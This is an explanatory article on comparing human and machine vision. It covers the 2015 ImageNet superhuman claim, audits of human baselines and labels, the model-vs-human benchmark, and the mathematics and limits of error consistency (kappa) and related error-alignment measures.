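# Superhuman Scores and Humanlike Perception: What Comparisons of Human and Machine Vision Show

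## Superhuman scores and how machine vision is compared with human vision

Machine vision is the branch of computer science concerned with extracting information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows, where they are and how many there are. Since 2012 the field has relied mostly on neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on example images. Researchers can test these programs much as they test people, by presenting pictures and recording the answers, so they often compare the two. Some want to know whether the programs will work reliably outside the laboratory. Others hope that a network that recognised objects the way people do could serve as a model of human vision.

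A *classifier* is a model that gives an image one label from a fixed list. A *benchmark* is a set of test images with an answer key, used for scoring models. A *superhuman score* is a benchmark result above the accuracy that researchers measured for a stated group of people under stated conditions. A model's *representation* of an image is the pattern of internal activations that the image produces before the model gives it a label.

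Three designs come up repeatedly. A *convolutional neural network* (CNN) builds up image features from local patches. A *vision transformer* (ViT) splits the image into patches and passes information between every pair of them. A *vision-language model* learns from images and text together, either to match the two or to answer questions in words. The large general-purpose systems of 2026, usually called multimodal models, are vision-language models. All three designs do best on images like those in their training data. *Out-of-distribution* images, such as silhouettes and noisy photographs, differ systematically from the training images. Geirhos (2022), in *Do machines see like humans?*, notes that people have little trouble with even severe distortions.

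### The claim of 2015

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94% on ImageNet and described it as the first result to surpass human-level performance, which it put at 5.1%. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The error is "top-5", meaning that the model gives five categories and is wrong only if the official label is not among them. The 4.94% came from combining the predictions of several CNNs. The best single network had an error of 5.71%, which is worse than the human figure.

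That human figure was one person's score. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that displayed a test photograph beside a scrolling list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The annotator clicked on five categories. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not know that a suitable category existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who practised first. Annotator A1 practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and missed 5.1%. A2 practised on 100, then labelled 258 and missed 12.0%. Compared with A2, the best entry of 2013 was already superhuman, with an error of 11.2%.

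The margin in the 2015 claim is also too small to support it. A1's 5.1% error rate was measured on 1,500 images, so sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points in either direction. The gap between A1 and the network was 0.16 points.

ImageNet has well over a hundred dog breeds, and Russakovsky and colleagues traced 37% of A1's errors to fine distinctions among dogs, monkeys, snakes and birds. Another 24% came from not knowing that the right category was on the list, so the contest tested a person's memory of the categories at least as much as their sight. For GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, 21% of errors involved small or thin objects, 13% involved photographs with colour or contrast filters, and a few involved sketches, statues and plush toys. None of A1's errors were of the small-object kind. Out of 1,500 images, A1 failed on about 76 and GoogLeNet on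 about 102, and both failed on only 30.

### Audits of the baseline and of the labels

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with five people, who trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and took advice from a dog-show judge. Each then labelled 2,000 images, at a median of 26 seconds per image. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories (a desk with a screen, a mouse and a mug), but the official key accepts only one. The study instead used "multi-label accuracy", which counts an observer's single guess as correct if it names any category present in the image.

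Half the images came from ImageNetV2, a second test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' ordinary accuracy is 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent for an ordinary CNN, the best model of early 2020, and three of the five people.

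| Observer | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| FixResNeXt (best model) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A (lowest) | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person E (highest) | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

All five people outscored the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points. When the animal images were excluded, even the least accurate person beat the best model of 2020. No person's accuracy changed by more than one point between the two test sets, whereas every model's fell by at least five. The images that everybody missed follow the same pattern as A1's errors. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while all 72 models missed the same 27 images, 19 of which were of objects such as a cup or a nail.

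One fair criticism of this study is that its authors did the labelling themselves, and three of them had helped to write the answer key. This probably does not change the result, because they stayed away from the images for six months before their training, and the two labellers who had never seen the key both beat the best model. Still, five devoted researchers are not a representative sample, and their scores are closer to what a person can achieve with great effort than to how people usually perform.

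Researchers have also checked the labels used to score models. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the public test photographs on which researchers usually report scores, and dropped 3,163 images that ended up with no label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had experts inspect labels flagged by an algorithm. The experts found fault with 41% of them. They also found fault with 16% of the unflagged labels, mostly because more than one label applied.

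The most thorough revision so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators checked the whole validation set with help from detection software and multimodal models, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images contain objects from several categories, and 3.8% contain nothing from the listed categories. Of the 48,114 images with a valid category, 4,150 have a wrong original label, so an observer who made no mistakes could score at most 91.4% against the original labels. EVA-02, a vision transformer and the strongest model tested, scores 91.3%.

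When the old and new labels disagree and the image has a single valid category, EVA-02 matches the corrected label only 36% of the time. GPT-5.4, a general multimodal model, matches it 46% of the time, even though it scores far lower on ImageNet as a whole (78% under the new labels). Models tuned on ImageNet have probably learned some of its labelling habits, including its mistakes. At this level, a higher score on the original labels can reflect a closer fit to those habits rather than better recognition, so comparing a model's error rate with the human 5.1% is no longer very informative.

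### Four things that "perceiving the same" could mean

Even with better labels, accuracy would reveal little about perception. Suppose a person and a network sort the same ten photographs into cats, dogs and trucks, and each gets eight right. Their perception could still match or differ in at least four ways.

Equal scores do not guarantee that a person and a network give the *same answers*. The person may have missed two dogs in fog, and the network two trucks photographed from above. Even if both missed the same two dogs, the person could have called them cats and the network trucks. Error consistency (κ), the usual statistic for this comparison, measures how much two observers agree in which images they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone predict.

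The person and the network might use the *same cues*, or the person may go by the animal's outline and the network by its fur. Cat outlines come with cat fur in ordinary photographs, so both strategies give the same eight correct answers, and we can tell them apart only with an image that separates shape from texture. Surroundings are also a cue. When Volkov and colleagues cut each labelled object out of its photograph and presented it alone, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%. Much of that drop is probably due to training on whole photographs, where objects are large and have a setting.

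A person and a network might have the *same insensitivities*, meaning that any change that makes no difference to one makes no difference to the other. But a faint pattern that no person notices might change the network's answer from "cat" to "truck". None of the ten photographs contains such a pattern, so this weakness would not affect the network's score of eight.

Or they might share a *similarity structure*. A person asked which of the three kinds is the odd one out will pick the truck. A network could represent dogs and trucks as similar, because both tend to appear outdoors, and still draw its category boundaries in the right places.

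A network's score does not show whether it gives the same answers as a person, uses the same cues, is insensitive to the same differences or judges the same images to be similar. None of these implies another, either. If the person and the network had agreed on all ten photographs, we would know that their answers matched on those photographs but not whether the rest did. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), a psychology paper on sensitive comparisons of human and machine perception, cites work on whether humans and machines of comparable overall accuracy differ in their errors, their biases and the illusions that fool them.

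### The standard experiment

To compare answers image by image, one needs people and models to classify the same pictures under known conditions. The usual source is the model-vs-human benchmark of Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 90 observers in 85,120 trials. A trial goes like this:

1. The observer sits in a darkened chamber, 107 cm from a calibrated monitor.
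2. An image appears in the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds. It covers three degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of two thumbs at arm's length.
3. A mask of random noise replaces it. The noise has about the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a natural scene.
4. The observer picks one of 16 everyday categories, such as airplane, bicycle, cat, clock, knife or truck. There is no option to abstain, which makes it a *forced choice*.

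The short exposure and the mask limit the time the brain has to send signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones. This makes the comparison fairer, because most of the networks pass information through only once, from input to output. The networks receive the same images at 224 by 224 pixels. Those trained on ImageNet answer in 1,000 categories, so the researchers map their answers onto the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific.

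The images come in 17 sets, all altered. Five sets each contain one kind of image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object class with the texture of another. The other twelve sets use degradations such as added noise, lower contrast, blur, rotation and false colours, most of them at several strengths. Several observers classified the same images. In an earlier version of the twelve degradation experiments, different people saw different images, so the results could be used to compare average accuracy but not to check whether a model and a person fail on the same picture.

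Geirhos and colleagues tested ninety people, a small sample compared with online surveys. They defend the choice because a laboratory let them control viewing distance, eyesight and timing to the millisecond, and because each observer completed many trials. For low-contrast images shown for a fifth of a second, that control seems more valuable than a larger sample tested on uncalibrated laptops.

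Models have largely caught up with people on accuracy. In 2021 the best vision transformer, trained on 14 million images, exceeded the human average over the 17 sets, and a CNN called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, exceeded it by a wide margin. These superhuman scores are relative to people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds, and Geirhos and colleagues say that people might do better with more time. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that models could still come considerably closer to human behaviour on the same benchmark, because it also scores κ and shape bias, the tendency to classify cue-conflict images by shape.

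### What makes a comparison fair

The two human baselines described so far handicap people in opposite ways. The ImageNet annotators had as long as they liked but struggled with a list of 1,000 labels, while the laboratory observers had 16 easy labels but almost no time. Others then quoted both results as "human performance".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, analyzes such handicaps using a distinction from linguistics and the study of infants. It separates *competence*, what a system knows or can do in principle, from *performance*, how it behaves on a given occasion. A baby drops its toys with no apparent regard for gravity, yet stares longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. The baby knows something about gravity, but its poor motor control hides this. Differences can also remain after a performance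 limit is removed. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, which might be due to their vocal tract, but a chimpanzee that researchers taught sign language still failed to acquire grammar.

For machines, Firestone recommends three kinds of correction, each with a case in which it changed the interpretation.

Networks respond to pixel changes too faint for people to see, but researchers can give them human limits. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of the networks and searched for changes that still fooled them, the altered images also fooled people who saw them briefly.

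Researchers can test people under the same limits as machines. A classifier cannot answer "none of these", which makes it less strange that some networks confidently label meaningless noise as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

A comparison can also fit the task to each party. An earlier study cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object, and found that human recognition collapses abruptly at a certain crop. The share of correct answers dropped by 0.71 in people but only by 0.14 in machines, and the study concluded that human vision uses features that the models lack. But the crops it tested were critical for people. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) looked for the crops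 critical for a network instead, and found that the network's confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99. Both people and machines show the abrupt collapse, but they need different fragments of the image.

These corrections all guard against reading too much into a difference between people and machines, but similarities can mislead too, as Funke and colleagues show. They made line drawings in which one contour was either closed or open, with stray line segments around it. People told the two apart 88% of the time, and a ResNet-50 retrained on the task managed 99.95%. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines became thicker or thinner or changed colour, which should hardly trouble a person. This suggests that it had not learned what a closed contour is. The researchers then trained a second network that can use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow a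 contour round. It still reached close to 90%, largely by spotting the loose end of a short line, so the task did not require the ability it was designed to test. The ResNet-50 seems not to have relied on that cue, since it coped with drawings on which the patch network failed, but nobody knows what it did rely on.

They generalise from such cases in a checklist, advising researchers to isolate the mechanism they care about, match the conditions for humans and machines, distinguish mechanisms that suffice for a task from those that are necessary for it, test whether a finding holds for other images, and be wary of assuming that a machine solves a problem the way a person would.

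The two papers disagree about one example. Firestone's example of a human-machine difference that survives fair testing is judging whether two shapes are the same or different. People find this trivial, but nine CNNs in an earlier study had performed at or near chance. Funke and colleagues gave a similar set of problems to a ResNet-50, a much deeper network than those in the earlier study, and it reached high accuracy with 28,000 training examples. It lagged on same-different problems when trained on only 1,000 examples, but people come to the test with a lifetime of practice. Firestone's method was sound, but the example was a poor one because results from small networks don't support a conclusion about machines in general, even when the test conditions are equal.

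### Elementary visual tests in 2026

The same caution applies to multimodal models, where a finding can be out of date within months. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other leading systems on 55 benchmarks in September. The table gives scores out of 100 for abilities with a human reference.

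| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Other five systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 98.9 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning, 2D | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning, 3D and multi-view | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | 94.1 |
| Mathematical problems with images | 92.5 | 78.8–82.3 | 78.7 |

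Compared with people, the systems do best on roughly the tasks that people find hardest. They score higher than people on mathematics, about the same on reading and flat spatial layouts, and furthest below them on recognising and telling apart what they are shown. However, the human scores were collected separately for each benchmark, under different conditions, so the last column does not describe any one group of people. Rasheed and colleagues also preferred benchmarks on which current systems still had room to improve, so a recognition score of 77 on these images is compatible with near-perfect recognition of ordinary ones.

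Selection matters even more for tests that researchers build around tasks easy for people and hard for machines. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results on 85 puzzles of 17 types, many of which require looking back and forth across a picture, for instance to count the separate regions in it. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The gap is real for those puzzles, but Claude Fable 5 scored 69.6 on the counting benchmarks in September's comparison. Depending on the pictures, one could defensibly conclude that the same model cannot count or that it counts fairly well. The July test also came too early to include GPT-6. Another July benchmark, *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), put 235 hand-picked questions to 38 models, and none scored above 60% on fine-grained perception such as counting objects.

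Newer models have been narrowing the gap with human vision but have not closed it. In November, *MarrBench* (2026) tested ten models on 54 classic vision tasks, scored out of 100. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. The margins of error are too wide to rank these three. All ten models did worse on real photographs than on computer-generated images, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 40.8 on the photographs. The scores have no human baseline, so they show that the tasks remain unsolved but don't directly measure a gap between models and people.

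It is less clear why such tasks are hard for systems that do well at mathematics. *BabyVision* (2026), a January study of visual tasks that young children solve, proposes that the models compress an image into something like a verbal description and lose the exact curve or edge on which the answer depends, whereas a person would match the shapes directly. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but the evidence for it is a reading of individual failures, and the failures illustrated come from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, now an old model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), an October benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause: misreading what the scene shows, missing what it implies, or reasoning badly from correct facts. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same cause. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5,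 assigned the causes, and biases in its labeling could have made them look more uniform than they are. If the figure is even roughly right, models from competing companies often fail for the same reasons, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that a person would see the same thing.

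## Error consistency: how it is calculated and what limits it

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed error consistency (κ) in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) as a way to compare people with networks image by image. It is calculated as Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960 to measure how far two raters agree when they sort the same items into categories. The idea of comparing image by image comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how people's responses depend on physical stimuli. In 1964 David Green argued for a "molecular" psychophysics that would predict a person's response on each trial, not only averages over trials or people. Green also expected accuracy to become a poor criterion for comparing models of perception once the models were good enough, which has now happened for ordinary photographs.

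### From two lists of answers to one number

The two observers classify the same images, and each answer counts as either right or wrong, so calling a dog a cat counts the same as calling it a truck. The *observed agreement* is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong.

Some of this agreement is luck. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of the images even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). So

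expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value that agreement could take. Identical lists give a κ of 1, unrelated errors give about 0, and observers who tend to miss different images get a negative value. A κ of −1 is possible only if each observer is right on exactly half the images and they never agree.

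*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) describes κ as a chance-corrected covariance. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the numerator of κ is exactly twice the covariance of the two lists. When the accuracies are equal, κ equals the ordinary correlation coefficient.

Suppose two people classify 100 photographs and each gets 75 right. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. If they are both right or both wrong on 80 photographs, κ is (0.80 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.47.

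If a model that gets 95 right replaces the second person, expected agreement rises to 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725. If all five of the model's errors fall on photographs that the person also missed, both are right on 75 photographs and both wrong on five, so the lists again match on 80. But κ is (0.80 − 0.725) / 0.275, or about 0.27. This is lower than the score for the two people, who each missed ten photographs that the other got right, even though the person shared all of the model's errors. No other arrangement of the model's five errors would give a higher κ.

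### Why very accurate models score low

Geirhos and colleagues showed that observed agreement must lie between |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. The upper limit exists because the more accurate observer must be right on some images that the other missed. The table applies these limits to a person who is right 75% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Lowest possible κ | Highest possible κ |
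|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| 85% | 0.675 | 0.90 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.700 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.725 | 0.80 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.745 | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.750 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The result in the last row holds for any person who makes at least one mistake. A perfect model agrees with the person exactly when the person is right, so the observed agreement equals the person's accuracy. The expected agreement is p₁ × 1 + (1 − p₁) × 0, which is the same number, so κ is 0. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove this and note that it also holds for an observer who is always wrong. If both observers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero.

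A low κ for a very accurate model, such as a superhuman one, is uninformative until one knows how high it could have been. Suppose a network recognised objects from exactly the same cues as a person, and differed only in that it never blinked or lost concentration. If that were enough to make it perfect, its κ with the person would be 0, which researchers usually take to mean that two observers work independently of each other.

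One could divide κ by its highest possible value, and Klein and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal to rescale it between its limits. The model in the example would then score 1, but that score would be based on five photographs. Using images hard enough to lower the model's accuracy to the human level seems better. Model-vs-human rewards both accuracy and κ, but Wolff and colleagues point out that these goals conflict once a model exceeds human accuracy.

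The same limits apply to models that do much worse than people. In one experiment in *Beyond accuracy*, the average person identified 87% of line drawings correctly, while ResNet-50, a standard CNN, identified 14%. At those accuracies, κ cannot exceed about 0.05, no matter how the network works. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the CNNs 54%, so κ could be as high as 0.56.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Reviewer 2 raised this problem, doubting that κ separates accuracy from strategy and observing that people and CNNs differed most in κ where they differed most in accuracy. The reviewer asked for a test at similar accuracies and was satisfied with the authors' reply. The final paper includes ordinary ImageNet photographs, on which people and CNNs were both right about 96% of the time. This removes the mismatch in accuracy but leaves only about four errors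 per hundred images to compare. An appendix adds that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it", which seems right. The correction only ensures that observers whose errors are unrelated average a κ of 0 at any accuracy.

### Inferring a strategy from errors

Geirhos and colleagues introduced κ to find out whether two observers use the same strategy. They reason that observers with the same strategy would make errors on the same images, so consistent errors are necessary for a shared strategy. Consistent errors are not sufficient, however, because different strategies can produce the same results. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort a list by different steps but always produce the same output.

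Reviewer 1 thought the paper assumed the first part of this argument without defending it. A person and a network might use very similar high-level strategies and differ only in an early stage, such as how they represent colour, and still make errors on different images. Whether this refutes the argument depends on what "strategy" covers. If it covers everything between the pixels and the answer, the two use different strategies, and a low κ correctly indicates this. But a low κ doesn't show where the difference lies or whether it is deep.

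A high κ can also mislead, because some images are hard for everyone. Suppose two observers make unrelated errors, and each is right on 95% of 100 clear images and 10% of 100 badly degraded ones. Within each group, κ is 0. When the groups are combined, observed agreement is 0.86 and expected agreement is 0.50, which gives a κ of 0.72. Model-vs-human reduces this problem by calculating κ separately for each strength of each distortion and then averaging. But images within each of these groups still differ in difficulty. Almost any observer will struggle more with a dog half hidden behind a fence than with one on a lawn, so a moderately positive κ is weak evidence that two observers use the same cues.

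### κ as a share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues explain κ by imagining that the second observer copies the first on a random share of the images, errors included, and answers the others independently. If both have the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied. For example, if both are right 75% of the time and the second copies on 40% of the images, they agree on all of those and, by chance, on 62.5% of the remaining 60%, which makes 77.5% in total. Then κ is (0.775 − 0.625) / 0.375, which is 0.40. The copying is hypothetical, so a κ of 0.40 between a network and a person means only that they agree as much as they would with 40% copying.

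If the accuracies differ, the copied share c is multiplied by a mismatch factor f:

κ = c × f, where f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the observer whose answers are copied. For the person at 75% and the model at 95%, f is 0.375 / 0.275, or about 1.36, so the highest possible κ of 0.27 corresponds to a copied share of 0.20. Out of 100 answers, the model copies 20 from the person, including five wrong ones, and gets the other 80 right, which gives it 95% accuracy.

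But one could equally assume that the person copied from the model. Then f is about 0.35, and the same κ of 0.27 means that the person copied 79% of the model's answers and got all the others wrong. The data do not favour either assumption, so when accuracies are far apart, κ does not correspond to a single share of copied answers.

For this reason, Klein and colleagues recommend images that people get right about half the time. Then f is 1 whatever the model's accuracy, and κ is again the share of answers the model copied from the person. This makes κ easier to interpret but does not raise its limit. If a person is wrong half the time, a model that is right 95% of the time can copy at most 10% of that person's answers, so its κ cannot exceed 0.10, and the κ of a perfect model is still 0.

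### How many images a reliable κ needs

In the example with five model errors, the person also missed all five photographs, and κ was 0.27. If one of the model's errors had been on a photograph the person got right, κ would have been 0.20. With three such errors, it would have been 0.05, close to the value expected by chance. A few images can therefore determine the result, yet many studies have reported κ without a margin of error.

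Klein and colleagues calculate the margin by *bootstrapping*. They draw n images at random from the n tested, returning each image after the draw, so some come up more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate κ, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, this range was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images. That width is roughly as large as the gap between people and models on model-vs-human, where each condition (one strength of one distortion) has between 160 and 640 images. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of images, it should be about 0.3 at 160 images and 0.13 at 1,000.

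The estimates are also too low when there are few images and an observer is almost always right, because some of the random draws will then contain none of that observer's errors and give a κ of 0.

Klein and colleagues applied the method to the 52 models of the original model-vs-human study, redoing the whole chain of averages 10,000 times. People remained clearly more consistent with one another than any model was with people, but each model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall order was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 between it and the recalculated rankings. Because τ is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, this means that about 94% of pairs kept their order, not 88% as the paper states.

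The gap between people and models is not a product of sampling noise, but bootstrapping cannot rule out that part of it comes from unequal accuracy. People's accuracies are closer to one another's than to the models', which allows higher values of κ between people. Dropping the conditions with a large mismatch would address this but make the models' scores incomparable, because those conditions differ from model to model and each model would then face a different test.

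The second reanalysis concerned Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and includes κ on the model-vs-human images. Because Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, Klein and colleagues simulated them with the copying model, assuming for each network an accuracy in the middle of the range that its κ allowed. A vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to text, came first among the 30 best, but any of the top ten could have been second. These ranges rest on simulated answers, so they are less certain than those for model-vs-human.

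For new experiments, they advise collecting at least 1,000 answers per observer and choosing images on which accuracy is around 75% and never above 90%. They also warn against very low accuracy. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that people did no better than guessing in 11 of 65 conditions drawn from model-vs-human, and they exclude such conditions when comparing models with people. The 75% target is a compromise with the earlier advice to aim for 50%, partly because people lose motivation when they fail too often. The higher target does little harm if the model's accuracy is close to the person's. For example, f is 1.15 when the person's accuracy is 75% and the model's is 85%.

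### People do not always agree with themselves

Another source of noise is that a person may give different answers to the same image, whereas a network usually gives the same one. Using more images does not help with this. In *Decision-margin consistency*, Alvarez and Konkle had 45 people classify line drawings online. Each person saw 80 drawings, each shown twice for 50 milliseconds. The κ between a person's first and second answers was only 0.54, and between different people's answers it was 0.31.

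A network that reproduced one person's vision exactly, but without the random element, would therefore score well below 1 against that person's single answers. Noise also lowers the human-human ceiling, the agreement that people reach with one another, so the ceiling of 0.31 for line drawings makes people's perception look more different than it is. The correlation between two people's answers was 0.33, and between one person's two sets of answers it was 0.55. The standard correction for noise divides the first by the second, which puts the underlying correlation between people at about 0.6.

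The ceiling is also an average. Athreya and Malladi, for example, take the mean κ over all pairs among ten people on 80 silhouettes. A model that matches this mean is about as consistent with people as a typical person is, though some pairs of people may be more consistent with each other. With only 80 images, the κ of any single pair is very uncertain.

To remedy this, Alvarez and Konkle propose comparing how difficult each image is for the two observers. For a network, they use the *decision margin*, the gap between its activation for the right category and its highest activation for a wrong one. Such activations can't be read off in a person, so for people they use the share who classified the image correctly. They then correlate these values across images. Agreement between people is much higher by this measure than by κ, while agreement between people and networks is only slightly higher.

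The decision margin is useful for studying superhuman models because it can be measured even on images that a model gets right. The model can be right by a wide margin or a narrow one, so even a perfect model could show a humanlike pattern of difficulty. But the method needs access to a network's activations, which companies rarely give for their best models, and it describes the average person rather than any individual. Alvarez and Konkle advise researchers to show each image to each person at least twice, whichever measure they use, so that they can estimate the noise.

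### Measures that count which wrong answer was given

κ ignores what the wrong answers were. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this with a multiple-choice exam. If two students fail the same questions, they may have the same gaps in their knowledge. If they also keep picking the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous. The paper introduces two measures that take the wrong options into account.

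*Misclassification agreement* uses only the images that both observers got wrong. It applies Cohen's kappa to the labels they gave:

misclassification agreement = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of these images on which both observers gave the same wrong label. The expected share, e, is calculated by multiplying the frequencies with which the two observers used each label, such as "cat", and adding up the products.

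*Class-level error divergence* compares the kinds of mistakes two observers tend to make, so they need not have seen the same images. For each true category, such as dog, the method calculates how each observer's wrong answers divide among the other labels, after adding half an answer to every label to avoid extreme results from small counts. It then compares the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from their average. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The final score is an average over categories that gives more weight to those with more errors. The method needs only a table of how often each category was mistaken for each other one, so researchers can apply it to old studies that never published individual answers.

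All three measures can give different results. Suppose two observers sort 100 photographs, including at least 40 of dogs, into 16 categories. Each sorts 80 correctly and misclassifies 20 photographs of dogs.

| Errors | κ | Misclassification agreement | Class-level error divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same 20 dogs; one always answers "cat", the other always "bear" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.63 |
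| They miss different dogs; both always answer "cat" | −0.25 | undefined | 0 |

In the first row, κ is perfect even though the observers never give the same wrong answer. In the second, κ is negative even though both observers confuse dogs with cats and make no other errors. The divergence in the first row would be 1 instead of 0.63 without the half answers added to every label.

Less extreme cases of this occur in real data. The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues compared people with one another on 14 of the 17 model-vs-human image sets. At very low contrast, people agreed closely about which images they could recognise but hardly at all about the wrong labels. Perhaps an object that faint is either visible or not, and people who cannot see it guess. The reverse happened with milder versions of one of the "Eidolon" distortions, which displace small parts of an image. There, κ was comparatively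 low but misclassification agreement was exceptionally high, both between people and between people and models. Moderate random noise and moderate blur gave similar values of κ, but people shared far more wrong answers under noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that moderate distortions can create a "false lead" by making one wrong category look right to many observers.

Some disagreements between the measures may simply reflect which images were tested. Xu and colleagues (2024) found high κ with low misclassification agreement mostly on badly degraded images, where both observers did poorly. Low κ with high misclassification agreement was typical of easy images. They suspect that the test sets contained too few images that would have revealed the missing agreement or disagreement.

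Neither measure solves the problem of superhuman models. If a person is right 75% of the time, a model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one image in 80, so collecting 100 shared errors would take about 8,000 images. A perfect model shares no errors with anyone, which leaves misclassification agreement undefined. Class-level error divergence could still be calculated, but the model's side of the comparison would consist only of the added half answers.

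## Whether models make the mistakes people make

Geirhos and colleagues introduced κ for comparing people with networks in their 2020 paper *Beyond accuracy*, where they applied it to sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet. The networks ranged from AlexNet (2012) to ones with more than a hundred layers. Ten people each classified 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. In a separate experiment, two people classified ordinary photographs.

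The CNNs agreed with one another more than people did on all three kinds of altered image. The highest κ between two networks was 0.79, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth (121 layers versus 18) and in how their layers connect. The κ between CNNs and people was close to zero on the cue-conflict images and the line drawings.

Another network, CORnet-S, made much the same errors as a standard CNN, although it was modelled on the brain areas that recognise objects in primates, with connections that feed signals back, and led the Brain-Score ranking. On cue-conflict images, people had an average κ of 0.33 with one another. CORnet-S had a κ of 0.07 with people, the same as the ordinary ResNet-50 and slightly below AlexNet's 0.08. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71.

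Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies. The line drawings are weak evidence for this, because ResNet-50 recognised too few of them for its κ to be informative. Silhouettes were a fairer test, and on those the networks with better ImageNet scores made more humanlike errors. On ordinary photographs, the networks with better scores made less humanlike errors. The similarity among the CNNs seems to me the more reliable finding. It also matters in practice, because combining several networks helps most when they fail on different images.

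### Larger training sets and unfamiliar distortions

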